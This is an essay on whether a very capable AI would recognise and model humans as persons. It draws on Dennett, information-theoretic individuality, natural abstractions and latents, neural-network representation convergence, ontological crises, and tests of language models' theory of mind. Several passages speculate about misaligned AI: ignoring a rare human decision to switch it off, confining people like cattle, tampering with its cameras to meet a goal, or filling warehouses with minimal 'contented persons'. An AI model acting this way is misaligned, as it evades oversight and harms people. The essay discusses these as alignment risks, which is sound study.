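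### What the Martians would miss

Dennett replies with the case of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. A Martian predicts the exact motions of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But the broker could have dialed with another finger or used other words, or someone else could have placed the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A Martian that didn't see what these possible events have in common would be missing a real pattern. In the same way, nobody understands an engine without knowing that many different devices could serve as its spark plugs.

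Dennett then imagines a Martian and a human competing to predict what will happen after the phone rings in Mrs. Gardner's kitchen. Both hear only her side of the call. She repeats that the caller will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating much more, including how the car will brake to avoid a collision at a junction five miles away. Because the human knew nothing about the junction, the human's correct prediction would look like magic to the Martian.

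This is a good argument that the pattern exists regardless of who is looking. It is a weaker argument that the Martians would use the pattern, since they can predict the car's arrival without it. They could also discover that the broker's choice of finger made no difference, but only if they thought to repeat the calculation with a different finger.

Dennett notices a flaw in the story. By competing with the human, the Martian already treats that human as having beliefs and wanting to win. Dennett concludes that the Martians might fail to see us as agents but couldn't lack the concept of an agent, because beings that observe, theorize and communicate must see themselves as agents. This is plausible for beings that talk to each other, but less so for a single system with nobody to talk to. Even if the Martians had the concept, they might never apply it to humans, much as the patient S.M. could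 discuss moving shapes as people but didn't do so unprompted.

### Patterns as short descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. His example is a set of pictures, each made of 900 black or white dots. The dots form five black bars, but a program has changed some of them at random.

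Listing every dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The alternative is to state the rule for the bars and then say which dots break it. With an efficient code, this takes about

L = R + 900 × H(q), where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂ (1 − q)

R is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and q is the share of dots that break it. If R is 50 (an invented figure), the lengths are as follows.

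| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total bits | Saving over a full list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 73 | 123 | 777 |
| 10% | 422 | 472 | 428 |
| 25% | 730 | 780 | 120 |
| 33% | 823 | 873 | 27 |
| 50% | 900 | 950 | −50 |

Ordinary image compression behaves similarly. Geometry Matters reproduces a figure by Tyler Millhouse in which six 65 KB pictures shrink to between 1 KB and 65 KB, depending on how much noise they contain.

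The bars are still a real pattern even when a quarter of the dots don't fit it. By the same standard, the intentional stance can describe something real about people even if its predictions are often wrong.

It also saves far more work than the rule for the bars. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if a brick flies at his head. Predicting this physically would mean tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals through his nerves to his muscles.

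Dennett's most useful example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, which is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbors are on, becomes or stays on if exactly three are, and is otherwise off. Anyone who knows the rule and the present grid can predict every future step perfectly. These cells can form a general-purpose computer, so one could build a chess player from roughly ten trillion of them. An observer could then predict white's move by calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or by working out the best move for white. The second method is riskier, because the program may play badly or a stray group of cells may drift in and break it. But it takes far less calculation, so even an observer who can predict every cell has a reason to use it, unless calculation takes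 no time or resources.

### How much computing power would remove the need

Even a very capable AI would need shortcuts to predict humans, because any mind made of matter needs physical resources to calculate. A human body contains about 7 × 10²⁷ atoms. If a computer needed a million atoms to track each one, it would have to weigh roughly as much as a million people to track a single person. It would also have to track the air, the food and everybody that person met. Before it could start, it would have to measure where all the atoms were, and small errors in those measurements could grow.

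A mind that uses shortcuts to predict humans need not use ours, which are beliefs and desires. An insurer can predict how many people in a city will die next year without considering what any of them believes. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a pattern so much better than beliefs and desires that scientists will stop using those concepts. Dennett doubts this because such a detailed description may be too cumbersome to use.

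More computing power would change those odds. In another of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on a series of dots using a simple rule that is often wrong, while Brown uses a complicated rule that is wrong less often, and both get rich. A mind with plenty of computing power could use rules more like Brown's, and might find patterns in what we dismiss as people's whims.

But an AI that found a better pattern could still see persons. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, interpreting a woman called Ella. Their predictions are about equally good overall, but only Brown expects her to kill herself. Dennett argues that even if she does, there may be no further fact about which of them described her real beliefs, because Jones can count this among the errors he always expected to make. Both interpretations are still about Ella. Similarly, an AI could explain her behavior using some feature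 of her brain chemistry that we have no word for, instead of her beliefs, and still be tracking one person.

### Cells, persons and firms

Such a mind might not track individuals at all. Dennett borrows an example from the philosopher William Wimsatt, in which an insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants, and both get fed. An AI that needed to predict only total electricity demand could likewise average over people.

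Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, propose a way to find individuals without deciding beforehand what they look like. They imagine visitors to a distant planet who take many measurements over time and divide the measured variables into a possible individual, S, and its environment, E. S counts as an individual to the extent that its present state tells the visitors about its next one:

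A* = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ) = H(Sₙ₊₁) − H(Sₙ₊₁ | Sₙ)

The first H is the uncertainty about the next state, in bits, and the second is the uncertainty left once the present state is known. Suppose a shop is open on half of all days. If it opens at random, knowing whether it is open today doesn't help predict tomorrow, so it scores 0. If it does the same as the day before 90% of the time, knowing whether it is open today reduces the uncertainty about tomorrow from 1 bit to 0.47, so it scores 0.53.

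Krakauer and colleagues add two measures that separate the individual's contribution from its surroundings:

- A = I(Sₙ₊₁; Sₙ | Eₙ) is what the system's present state adds for someone who already knows the environment. They use it to find "colonial" individuals, such as groups of microbes that depend on constant exchange with their surroundings.
- nC = I(Sₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Sₙ) is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system. It picks out cases like a whirl in a heated fluid, where the surroundings do most of the work.

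None of these is a test for agency. A clock's hour hand, for example, is entirely predictable from its past and scores about 3.6 bits if an observer records which of the twelve hours it shows.

It is also hard to use the measure to find where an individual ends. A* never goes down when the observer moves part of the environment into the system, so a couple scores at least as high as either partner, and a civilization at least as high as anyone in it. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that finding an exact boundary would require a penalty for size. They accept that individuality comes in degrees and that individuals can contain other individuals. They point out that a human body holds about 30 trillion human cells and 37 trillion microbes.

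Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, applied the measure to simulated ecosystems and adjusted the scores for size. The simulation had 1,024 possible species, which helped or harmed each other, reproduced and mutated. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species, although the simulation had no rule about groups. When the mutation rate rose slightly above 0.04, single species scored highest. Above about 0.05, no stable populations remained to score. The highest-scoring unit on the same measure therefore depended on the mutation rate. If human societies are similar, a mind that used this measure might score firms or families highest in settled times and persons highest during an upheaval.

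Prediction can also favor large units because, as Krakauer and colleagues note, slow, averaged quantities can be better predictors than the fluctuating behavior of the parts. For example, it is easier to predict when a city's rush hour will start than when a particular driver will leave home.

In *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019), the biologist Michael Levin looks for goals instead of predictability, defining a self by the range of events in space and time that it can measure, model and try to affect. A single cell manages conditions in and around itself, but cells together can pursue much larger goals. When experimenters moved the developing eyes and jaws of tadpoles to the wrong places, the organs traveled along unusual paths and stopped once they had formed a largely normal frog face. A person's goals extend further still and, as *Bioelectric networks* notes, may concern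 the whole planet long after that person's death.

A firm or a state can have goals on a larger scale than those of any of its members. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin (2022) says that selves can overlap, contain one another, and compete or cooperate across levels. A larger agent isn't always more powerful. A village choir can choose songs and recruit tenors, but most of its singers can do far more on their own. This use of "goal" may seem too generous, since it applies to almost anything that keeps itself stable. Levin replies that researchers should test whether describing a system by its goals helps them predict and control it.

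An AI that treated firms or states, rather than individual people, as the agents to protect could be disastrous for people even if all its predictions were correct. An AI helping a firm might find that the firm grew fastest without its employees. One serving a state at war might regard soldiers as the state's means of defense, much as a doctor regards a patient's white blood cells.

An observer would, however, have good reasons to find persons among these other units. If someone tells a woman a phone number, her fingers can dial it and her voice can repeat it, but her neighbor can do neither until she passes it on. Information spreads within one person far more easily than between two, and an observer could notice this without any idea of what a person is. Levin's "axis of persuadability" provides a more practical reason. Changing what a clock does means altering its parts, whereas a thermostat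 needs only a new setting and a dog can learn from rewards. A good argument can completely change what a person does, even if whoever makes it knows almost nothing about brains. An AI could try to steer someone cell by cell, but Levin calls such micromanagement intractable. As long as people run firms and states, persuading a person is also the easiest way to change what a firm or a state does.

### Differences of speed

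A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than a human brain would have almost 14 hours to think while someone spoke a five-second sentence. An eight-hour working day would give it about nine years. People might seem to it as plants seem to us, motionless unless it looked again after a long interval.

In an earlier version of *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer and colleagues suggested that differences in speed could help an observer find organisms, because organisms typically change quickly relative to their environments. The relevant comparison is between a person and that person's own surroundings, so speed could still help a mind surrounded by fast software find humans, even if they seem like part of the environment next to that software. In a recording of someone crossing a room, the person moves and the walls don't, whether the recording plays at normal speed or 10,000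 times slower.

Being slow doesn't prevent something from being modeled as an agent either. Dennett advises gardeners in places where late spring storms are common to plant apple varieties that are "particularly cautious about concluding that it is spring". A gardener can use this description without watching the tree respond to the weather. Time-lapse film shows a bean shoot swinging around until it meets a pole and then climbing it. A fast AI could likewise speed up recordings of people, and it would have much more time than a gardener to think about each movement.

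Speed is more of a problem when the AI has to decide something. Waiting overnight for a person's answer could take up years of its thinking time, so it would have a reason not to ask. If its plan lasts ten seconds, it can often treat people as fixed without making a serious error, as someone planning an afternoon's walk treats the coastline as fixed. But a plan to build a power station has to allow for what people will do during construction, because concrete takes just as long to set however fast the AI thinks. An AI that planned only ten seconds at a time might find that people hardly moved during any of its plans, and never notice how a day's worth of those plans had affected them.

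### When a planner has to predict people

Any planner has a reason to predict whatever affects its results. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *General agents contain world models*. They show that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment (the probability of each result of each action), however it was built or trained.

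The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose an AI sends forms to a clerk, who signs 70% of them. An experimenter asks it to send 100 forms and to bet beforehand on whether more than k of them will come back signed. A competent agent bets yes when k is 20 and no when k is 90. The value of k at which it switches, somewhere near 70, shows the signing rate its bets imply, so the experimenter doesn't have to look inside the AI.

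The error in the recovered model has a limit:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

P is the true probability of a result, and P̂ is the estimate of P from the agent's choices. For goals with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, P̂ is within about 0.07 of P when n is 101, and within about 0.007 when n is 10,001. An agent that can carry out longer plans must therefore have a more accurate model.

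The theorem applies to an environment with a finite number of states and at least two possible actions. The agent must see the whole state, the probabilities must not change over time, and every state must be reachable from every other. Real people break several of these conditions. A clerk gets tired of forms, has thoughts that no camera records, and will eventually die, after which no sequence of actions can bring him back. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and to agents that choose partly at random, and shows that competence at fewer goals is enough. This makes the theorem more relevant to AI systems that deal with people, but it doesn't address irreversible changes such as death.

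Richens and colleagues also show that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action need not learn a model. Even an agent with long plans can ignore rare events. With the same δ of 0.1 and n of 101, the permitted error for an event with a probability of 0.001 is almost 0.005, so the agent could treat the event as impossible. It could therefore ignore people's most important interventions, such as a general strike or a decision to switch a system off, because these may be rare.

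The AI could satisfy the theorem by treating the clerk as a lottery that pays out 70% of the time, without modeling him as an agent. Richens and colleagues say that their proof shows that an agent has a model, but not how the agent uses it. Still, modeling the clerk as an agent would let the AI predict his behavior with less new data when his circumstances change. If a new manager threatens to fire anyone who signs a form with a mistake in it, the lottery model fails, and the AI has to collect new data. An AI that knows that the clerk wants to keep his job and has heard the threat can predict at once that he will start reading the forms.

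This reason for modeling people depends on their influence. When horses filled city streets, cart drivers had to know what frightened the animals. Most drivers today know almost nothing about horses, though horses are no harder to understand than they were. Similarly, an AI whose power stations, factories and repairs didn't need people could be very good at achieving its goals while knowing little about what anyone wanted. It would probably keep the concept of a person, since storing what it had learned would take few resources. But it would have less reason to keep that knowledge up to date, unless it cared about people who could neither help nor harm it.

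Even while people still have influence, a planner that needs to predict them can make them easier to predict instead of understanding them better. A farmer who wants to know where his cattle will be tomorrow can shut the gate, which is simpler than studying their habits.

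## Whether different minds arrive at the same categories

An AI planner trying to confine people, as a farmer confines cattle, still needs a category to identify what to confine. Whether that category would match ours depends on how much the world determines which concepts a mind forms.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that many kinds of mind studying the same world will learn many of the same concepts, a claim he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. A metal gear, for example, contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but its effect on the rest of the gearbox depends almost entirely on its angle of rotation. Any mind that has to predict the gearbox therefore has a reason to track that angle and almost none to track a particular atom.

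The hypothesis is true only if the world allows short summaries of this kind, human concepts mostly correspond to them, and other minds learn them too. In *Natural Abstractions*, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan separate the hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical description of a natural abstraction, so the hypothesis could be right even if the mathematics turns out to be wrong.

A different kind of mind is more likely to share some human concepts than others. A commenter on Wentworth's post *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* suggests that another mind could recover a concept that depends mostly on the thing it refers to, and not on the history of the people who use it. That seems more plausible for "tree" than for "justice", which probably owes a lot to our evolved social instincts. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions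 than that human values are. If he is right, the hypothesis could give us some reason to expect an AI to identify humans and model them as agents, but much less reason to expect it to count them as moral patients.

### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when one mind's concept must be available to another. They imagine two minds, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each mind explains what it sees with a hidden variable, or latent, written Λ. Alice's latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

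- Mediation: Λ accounts for everything that the two parts have to do with each other. Once Alice knows Λ, learning about X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: Alice can work out Λ from either part alone, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both zero, or close to it. (H is again uncertainty in bits.)

The temperature of a gas in a sealed box approximately meets both conditions. A thermometer in either half of the box gives the same reading, and once we know the temperature, the positions of the molecules on the left give us almost no information about those on the right.

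This follows because Alice can work out her latent from either part, so it is information that the parts share. Bob's latent accounts for everything the parts share, so it must contain the information in Alice's, and anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers. If Bob's latent is natural too, the same argument works in reverse, and the two latents contain the same information.

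Wentworth and Lorell also show that no weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob's latent might be a complete record of X₁, which trivially accounts for whatever X₁ has in common with X₂. He would then have to work out Alice's latent from X₁ alone. His latent might instead be a complete record of X₂, so the guarantee requires that Alice's latent can be worked out from either variable alone.

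Alice and Bob must already divide what they observe into the same two parts and assign the same probabilities to everything that might happen in them. Bob's latent also has to explain the whole connection between the parts. A natural latent doesn't always exist, because two parts of the world may be related without sharing anything that an observer can infer from each.

Bob's latent may determine Alice's even if Bob never works hers out. The position of the pieces on a chessboard determines who would win with perfect play, but nobody can see this by looking at the board. Similarly, the record that Nozick's Martians have of every particle contains whatever natural latents there are in human behavior, so the theorem applies to them, but it doesn't imply that they would ever calculate one. Wentworth and Lorell expect minds with limited capacity to use natural latents, because these are the smallest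 summaries that suffice, but this is an intuition they have not proved.

### A coin, and then a person's goal

The theorem still holds when the conditions are only approximately true. If Bob's latent leaves ε₁ bits of the connection unexplained, and either part leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits of uncertainty about hers.

In Wentworth and Lorell's example, a coin has an unknown bias, with every value from always tails to always heads equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. Bob thinks in terms of the exact bias, while Alice thinks only about whether the coin comes up mostly heads. Bob's bias explains everything the two batches have in common, so ε₁ is zero. Alice can tell from either batch which kind of coin it is, except sometimes when the coin is almost fair. Averaged over all possible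 coins, one batch leaves her about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about what the other showed. Bob's concept therefore determines hers to within about 2 × 0.058, or 0.12 bits. This is a good translation, since complete uncertainty would be 1 bit.

We can try the same calculation on a person's goal, as an illustration that is not from the paper. Suppose a woman wants either to become a nurse or to open a bakery, with equal probability, and an observer sees her on two separate days. If one day is enough to identify her goal 99% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.08 bits. Any other mind that fully explained the connection between the two days would then have at most 0.16 bits of uncertainty about her goal. At 95%, the limit rises to 0.57 bits. At 80%, it is 1.44 bits, which is more than the 1 bit of uncertainty the observer started with, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Some days, such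 as one she spends in bed with flu, would not help identify her goal.

Her goal also fails the mediation condition. Someone who knew that she wanted to be a nurse could still learn about her on Thursday by observing her on Monday, because she would have the same walk, friends and bad knee on both days. To satisfy the condition, a latent has to include her habits, skills, memories and body as well as what she wants. This is closer to our concept of a person than of a goal, which is encouraging if we hope that other minds will recognize persons.

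The theorem is less encouraging about what such a mind would think the person wants. It treats two latents as the same if each determines the other, whatever they are called. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a reversed planner, who wants the opposite of what she seems to want and plans backwards. This gives a latent with exactly the same information as the ordinary one. Two minds could therefore agree perfectly about the pattern in the woman's behavior but disagree about which outcome would be good for her.

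The category "human" is an easier case than one woman's goal. *Natural Latents*, an earlier introduction to the idea, uses the example of dogs. Many individual dogs carry the same information about what dogs in general are like, separate from the details of any one of them. Similarly, if we split a city's population in half at random, an observer could learn from either half how tall people are, how long they live and that they talk. This information probably comes close to satisfying both conditions, and an observer could find it without any interest in people.

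### Whether trained networks converge

Comparing neural networks is one way to check whether different learners form similar concepts. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, with similar lists for inputs it treats as similar. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that could do more tasks had more similar representations. Their explanation is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

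They also compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the ten pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it and the ten captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption. The score is the share of pictures in the first list whose captions appear in the second. Language models that predicted text better matched the vision models more closely.

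Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, went further and trained a program to convert one text model's representations into another's. They gave each model a different set of a million texts, so the program never saw the same text represented by both. The program then had to match new texts among 8,192 candidates, and for most pairs of models it chose correctly more than 90% of the time.

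This is strong evidence that the text models organize language in a similar way. The program did much worse with CLIP, a model trained partly on images. When translating into CLIP's representations, it was right 35% of the time for the best text model and almost never for the worst. It also did worse on some kinds of text. For one pair of models, it scored 95% on text like the training data but 8% on medical records.

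Three groups re-examined the comparison between images and text in 2026. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) points out that larger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity by chance. Longer lists of numbers produce more accidental resemblance, and when researchers report the best match between any two layers, networks with more layers have more chances of a lucky match. To correct for this, the group shuffled the captions among the pictures and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled pairs produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and one common measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between ability and shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

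Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the shared neighbors mean much. With 1,024 pictures, the vision and language models they tested had a score of 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbors out of ten. With 15 million pictures, the score fell to 0.008. In the small set, a photograph of a car might have had only one other car near it, and both models would match it to that car. In the large set, the vision model could match it to a car in the same pose, and the language model to a caption about the same make of car. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbors.

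They also tested 55 language models to see whether the original trend had continued. It had not when they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, and newer models agreed with the vision models no more than older ones did. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well the models predicted text.

The third group thinks the main distinction is between which things a model relates and how far apart it puts them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest network of links that connects every item in each model. More capable models shared more of these links, which suggests some agreement beyond immediate neighbors, but they agreed much less on the links' lengths.

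Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree mainly because some use stricter tests than others. They found that about 88% of the links that You and colleagues' measure counts as shared join an item to its nearest neighbor, so the measure adds little to the simpler test. They also argue that the correction for lucky matches can remove a real trend, and that enlarging the collection makes the test stricter, which explains at least part of the fall that Koepke and colleagues found. They consider it still open whether networks converge overall. The safest reading is that image and text models agree on broad categories, but nobody has yet shown that they agree on finer distinctions.

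### How much of the agreement comes from shared human data

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" and extends it to the human brain. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes one such study, in which researchers used about 90% of the words to fit a simple linear map from a language model's word representations to recordings of brain activity. The map could then predict the brain's response to words left out of the fitting.

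We can't tell from these results how much of the agreement comes from the world and how much from people. People chose what to photograph for Wikipedia and wrote the captions. Most photographs have a subject, usually something that matters to humans and is roughly human in scale. A network trained on such pictures would easily separate people, dogs and cars even if those categories did not especially stand out in the world itself. The brain comparison has the same problem, since the language model learned from text that humans wrote.

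Shared design may also contribute to the similarity between models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random settings, before any training, scored 0.864 on a measure of similarity, while trained models scored 0.612. An untrained network has learned nothing about the world, so a high score on this measure can't by itself be evidence of shared concepts. The paper attributes the agreement that remains after training to similar architecture and data. That seems too strong as a general conclusion, because random settings would not explain why more capable models share more neighbors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the more modest objection that similar representations don't establish that they all represent one underlying reality.

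A better test would use learners with very different sources of data. Researchers could train one network on photographs and another on, say, radar, chemical sensors and ground vibrations, then check whether both had a category for people. None of these studies did anything like this. That gap matters little for an AI that already has our concepts from human text. But for a mind with other sources, trained networks provide little evidence, and the case for shared categories rests mainly on Wentworth's argument.

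### Clusters in the world and the interests of those who sort it

Philosophers have an older version of this disagreement. Richard Boyd argued that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because something causes them to. Humans typically walk upright, speak, use tools, recognize faces and have a body temperature of about 37°C. These properties go together because of common ancestry, how bodies develop and how adults bring up children. No single property is essential, so a man who can't walk or speak is still human. Boyd's account suits humans well and doesn't need the kind of strict definition that biologists have failed to find for life. On his account, another mind would also have a reason to use the category, because it could notice a few of the properties and predict the rest.

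The rival view is that categories depend on the interests of whoever uses them. Koepke and colleagues recall the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who held that each animal lives in its own perceptual world. A tick's world, for example, consists largely of differences in warmth. A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* gives Polynesian navigators as an example of how human cultures differ too. The navigators traditionally keep track of a voyage by picturing a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency refuge, although it sometimes didn't exist. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above, yet both groups could sail between the same islands.

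The same commenter points out that American law once gave landowners everything above their land. After the airplane was invented, the law changed so that they couldn't forbid flights. People wanted to do something that the old concept of ownership prevented, though the land itself hadn't changed.

Wentworth replies that a mind's interests affect which natural abstractions it uses, but not which ones exist. A tribe on the equator may have no concept of snow. But he thinks natural abstractions are separate, with nothing in between them, so two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow will have the same one. Otherwise, he argues, a child could not learn the word from a handful of examples. This is a fair argument about people, who have similar brains and needs, but it doesn't show that a mind with different needs would form the same categories.

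The two views are compatible for most purposes. The properties of humans cluster regardless of anyone's interests, but a mind's interests determine whether it uses that cluster as a category. An AI that runs a power grid might group people who dig up cables with storms and squirrels, because all three cause blackouts. It could learn that people differ from squirrels in many ways and still plan around the broader category.

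A category that doesn't exist in nature can also be worth learning if it influences what people do. Saturday is not physically different from other days, but anyone who wants to predict traffic has to know when it is. Similarly, a mind that had to predict what courts and hospitals do would learn whom they count as a person.

### What happens to a goal when its categories are replaced

Even if an AI shares our concept of a person and has the goal of protecting persons, it might later replace the ontology in which that goal was stated. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an AI that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The AI can't tell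 which states of the world satisfy its goal until it can translate the goal into the new physics.

De Blanc's method matches each state in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with probabilities, and chooses the matching under which each model best predicts what the other does. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it matches.

In the example, an AI believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table gives the match that de Blanc's program found and the value of each square for that goal. The last column applies the same match to a goal de Blanc did not consider, standing on the second square from the left.

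| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was the right-hand end | Value if the goal was the second square |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly to the new model, because the AI can see when it is at the end of a corridor. The other goal also carries over, but the AI now half-values a square that its old model didn't contain, and it can't determine from the old goal whether this is right.

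De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the AI's senses and possible actions stay the same. One could avoid the problem by stating the goal in terms of what the AI perceives, since its perceptions don't change when its theories do. But then an AI with the goal of seeing safe people could achieve it by tampering with its cameras.

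People usually handle such changes without much trouble. Wentworth observes that when scientists looked at wood under a microscope and found cells, nobody concluded that trees did not exist. People had been referring to whatever trees were, and were ready to learn more about them. The natural latents theorem offers some support for this. If "person" is a natural latent, any later theory that explains the same connections between the same parts of the world must still contain information about where people are.

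However, the theorem doesn't imply that the AI's goal would carry over with that information. An AI could know exactly which arrangements of matter counted as persons under its old theory and still regard that theory as a mistake, as chemists do with phlogiston. Whether it kept the goal would depend on how it was designed or trained to handle such changes in theory, and de Blanc's paper is an early attempt at a rule for handling them.

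### Central cases and boundaries

Almost all the support for shared categories concerns central cases. An adult who walks, talks and holds down a job has nearly all the properties in the human cluster, so different minds could weigh those properties very differently and still agree that she is human. In boundary cases, some of the properties are present and others are missing, so the classification depends on how a mind weighs them.

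A human embryo has the ancestry and DNA of a human but doesn't yet have most of the other properties, though it will usually develop them if all goes well. A mind that classified things by what causes their properties might group it with adult humans, but one that looked for goals in behavior would leave it out because an embryo's behavior shows none.

A digital copy of a person, by contrast, would have the person's behavior and memories but no human body. Copies also make it difficult to count people. Suppose someone makes a perfect copy of the woman who wants to be a nurse. A latent that explains her behavior on Monday and Thursday would explain her copy's equally well, at least until their lives diverged. A mind that used this latent might count one person in two places and see little loss in deleting one of the two, while a mind that counted bodies would find one human and one computer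 program.

Judgments about agency depend on where the observer draws the agent's boundary, and observers may draw it differently for people who merge with machines. If a man with a failing memory relied on an implant to recognize his children, one observer might treat the implant as part of him, and another might treat it as equipment that its manufacturer could switch off if he stopped paying.

Koepke and colleagues found that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently. This is the closest experimental evidence available, but it is indirect, because two models could arrange photographs of dogs differently and still agree on which photographs show dogs. Still, it suggests that agreement about the clear cases of a category is weak evidence of agreement about the borderline ones.

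Humans also have no single answer to what counts as a person for another mind to match. People disagree about embryos and have little experience with digital copies of people. An AI that learned our concept of a person perfectly would also learn this disagreement.

Boundary cases are few compared with the eight billion people who are obviously people, but a very powerful AI could make them much more common. If its goal were to have as many contented persons as possible, it would have a reason to look for whatever fit its concept of a contented person and required the fewest resources. That is unlikely to be an adult human, who needs food, housing and interesting work. The AI might instead fill warehouses with computers running the simplest program that it still classified as a contented person.

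## What current AI systems show about how machines classify humans

Researchers can already study how current AI systems classify things as persons. Most of these systems are language models, some of which also accept images. They learned the concept of a person from human writing, so the more useful experiments test when they apply it and how much it affects their choices.

### Moving triangles and a hidden block

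Psychologists now often use a set of short films based on Heider and Simmel's. The films show two triangles that drift at random, chase each other, or seem to persuade, mock or trick each other. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) showed twelve of the films to nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, and asked them to describe what happened. Three other AI models scored the descriptions from 0 to 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles.

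The models averaged 2.3 on the films of persuasion and trickery. In an earlier study, typical adults averaged 4.3 and autistic adults 2.9. Autistic adults have the concept of a person, so a low score doesn't show that a model lacks it. The models also saw each film as a single picture made of 16 still frames, which probably lost much of the timing. When the frames were numbered to show their order, five of the nine models attributed the most intention to the trickery films, less to the chases and the least to the random drifting, but none did when the frames had no numbers.

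Four of the models also saw the films in reverse, and their average scores hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models mostly ignore the order of events. That may be right, but when people watched Heider and Simmel's film in reverse, they still mostly saw human actions and told different stories about them. An average score for intention can't show whether the models' stories changed too.

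The researchers tested whether the same nine models could act on what someone else sees. Each picture showed three blocks and a person on the far side of a table, with a partition that hid one block from that person. Asked which blocks the person could see, the models were right 71% of the time. When the person asked for "the largest block" and the largest was the hidden one, the correct choice was the largest block the person could see. The models chose it only 12% of the time, and seven of the nine never did. Without the partition, all seven models that the researchers retested chose the right block every time.

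Adults make this mistake too, though less often. The models' score rose sharply, to 59%, when the prompt made them work out what the person could see before choosing a block. Like the patient S.M. with the moving shapes, they didn't use an ability they had until prompted.

### Persons, animals and machines inside a model

Researchers can also look for the category inside a model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) tested four small models on pairs of unfinished sentences such as "The bridge was inspected by the" and "The bridge was flooded by the". A person should come next in the first and something like a storm in the second. The models got both halves of a pair right 45% to 50% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

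The researchers took pairs that a model had got right and copied the activity of some of its internal connections from the first sentence into the second. They wanted to find the smallest set of connections that would shift the model's prediction most of the way from storms to people. In Qwen 3, under 2% of the connections were enough. The other models needed 7% to 13%, spread through much of the network, and the sets the researchers found worked only partly on related tasks. These models seem to have an internal distinction between people and things, but nobody has found a single part that handles it across tasks. The test used only words for people, such as "farmer" and "detective", so it doesn't show whether the models group animals with people or with things.

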